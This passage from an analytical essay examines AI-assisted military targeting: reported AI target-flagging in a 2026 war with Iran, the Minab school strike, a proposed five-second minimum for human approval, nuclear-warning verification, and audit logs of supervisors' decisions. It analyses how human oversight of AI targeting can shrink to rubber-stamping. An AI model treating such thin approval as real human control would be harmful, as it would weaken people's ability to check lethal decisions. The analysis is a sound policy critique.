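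Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violated the duty to take precautions, and that accepting a known 10% error rate meant accepting the virtual certainty of hitting unlawful targets. The first conclusion follows if the sources are right and further checks were feasible, as they probably are when managers set the pace. The error rate alone is weaker evidence of a violation, because every method of identifying people makes some mistakes. A court would also need to know what the 10% counted and which mistakes a feasible check would have caught.

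### The 2026 war with Iran and the Minab school

Lyngaas reports that the United States has used AI more heavily in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Multiple sources told CNN that tools including Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led American forces in the region until 2025, said that the system he had built could attack more than 1,000 targets a day and that his successor was using it against Iran. At 1,000 a day, the average is one target every 86 seconds. That rate is for the whole command, so it does not measure how long anyone spent on an approval.

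Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. In Bloomberg's June report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official similarly said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements could both be true of a supervisor who approves in four seconds without seeing any contrary evidence. Neither specifies what the person approving knows or how often they refuse.

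The doctrine revised in April points towards a smaller human role. Bloomberg reports that it foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, and even fully autonomous systems if the speed of war requires them. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

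The strike most often raised in this debate hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab in February, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Iranian state media said at least 168 children were killed, while Bloomberg estimates 120. Some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. When Lyngaas wrote in May, the Pentagon was still investigating, and it was unclear whether AI had played any role in the error. The preliminary finding about the building's military past and the dividing fence is compatible with a mistake by people, software or both.

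It is also unknown how much time the person who approved the strike had to decide, or whether they saw a recent picture of the site. Without those facts, nobody can tell whether the approval was a mistaken judgment or a formality. Lyngaas thought the commander had probably received bad information. If so, and if nobody could feasibly have checked that information, the approval may have been a reasonable judgment.

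### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon can carry out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate delay would be exempt. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* applies a similar notice requirement to waivers under the existing policy.

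The proposal is attractive mainly because it would make human approval the default and require a military to justify each exception. Its five-second figure has weaker support. ARI cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. In one of the studies, a driving experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), 34 people watched animated traffic for one to 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a plan. Their placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20. An air-defence officer often has to judge that kind of change over time, and a targeting supervisor may need facts that are not on the screen.

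ARI also claims that an operator can't understand and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which makes the difference between automatic and manual control meaningless. If so, its own five-second rule would not produce meaningful control. ARI calls the rule a necessary first condition and accepts that supervisors also need training, suitable displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Its main example is also weak, because ARI puts the time available in the Tornado shootdown at less than ten seconds, whereas the British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute.

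The strongest practical objection to a compulsory wait is that the delay can kill the people a weapon is defending. Suppose a ship detects a missile 8 km away, closing at 900 metres a second, and must hit it at least 2 km away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second. The crew has about 4.7 seconds to decide, so a compulsory five-second wait would let the missile through. ARI's exemption avoids this problem, but it removes the rule from the engagements where people have the least time.

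Where the five-second minimum would apply, it might change little, since the Gaza source's 20 seconds is already four times as long. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. At four minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours, or nine people working eight-hour shifts. Targets arrive unevenly and need other staff too, but these figures suggest that a large military could spend much longer reviewing most planned attacks. A minimum based on how long the necessary check takes would do more than a single figure for every weapon, though officials would find it harder to write and enforce.

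### Whether AI buys time or leaves a better record

Amoroso and colleagues examine whether AI would give people more time to think during a nuclear warning, as supporters of military AI often argue faster machines do. A missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but people would have to verify the warning because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. They could not tell from the software's high average accuracy whether a particular alarm was real. The software might also make errors that no human observer would, and its reasoning might be too opaque to check quickly.

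Whether AI gives decision-makers more time therefore depends on how much earlier it warns them and how much longer its alarms take to verify. If a warning comes two minutes earlier but takes three minutes longer to verify than one from the old system, they lose a minute. If verification takes no longer, they gain two. Amoroso and colleagues show that the gain is uncertain, but they don't rule it out.

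In conventional targeting, the organisation decides whether to use the time that software saves to review each nomination for longer or to send reviewers more nominations. The Gaza sources described reviewers being sent more nominations, and Kurilla presented the number of targets struck as an achievement of the American system.

AI could also check the nomination itself. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. If the map labels a building as a school, the supervisor could see that within seconds. The check would not help where the map is wrong, and supervisors might come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is military.

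Software can also leave a better record. Investigators know what the Vincennes crew overlooked only because of the Aegis tapes. A targeting program could store the evidence on the screen, how long the supervisor spent on it, and each refusal or request for delay. This log would show whether refusals occur and whether contrary evidence was available. It would not prove that the supervisor took in the evidence, since people can look at something and miss it. Managers could also use the log to rank supervisors by speed, which would discourage refusals.
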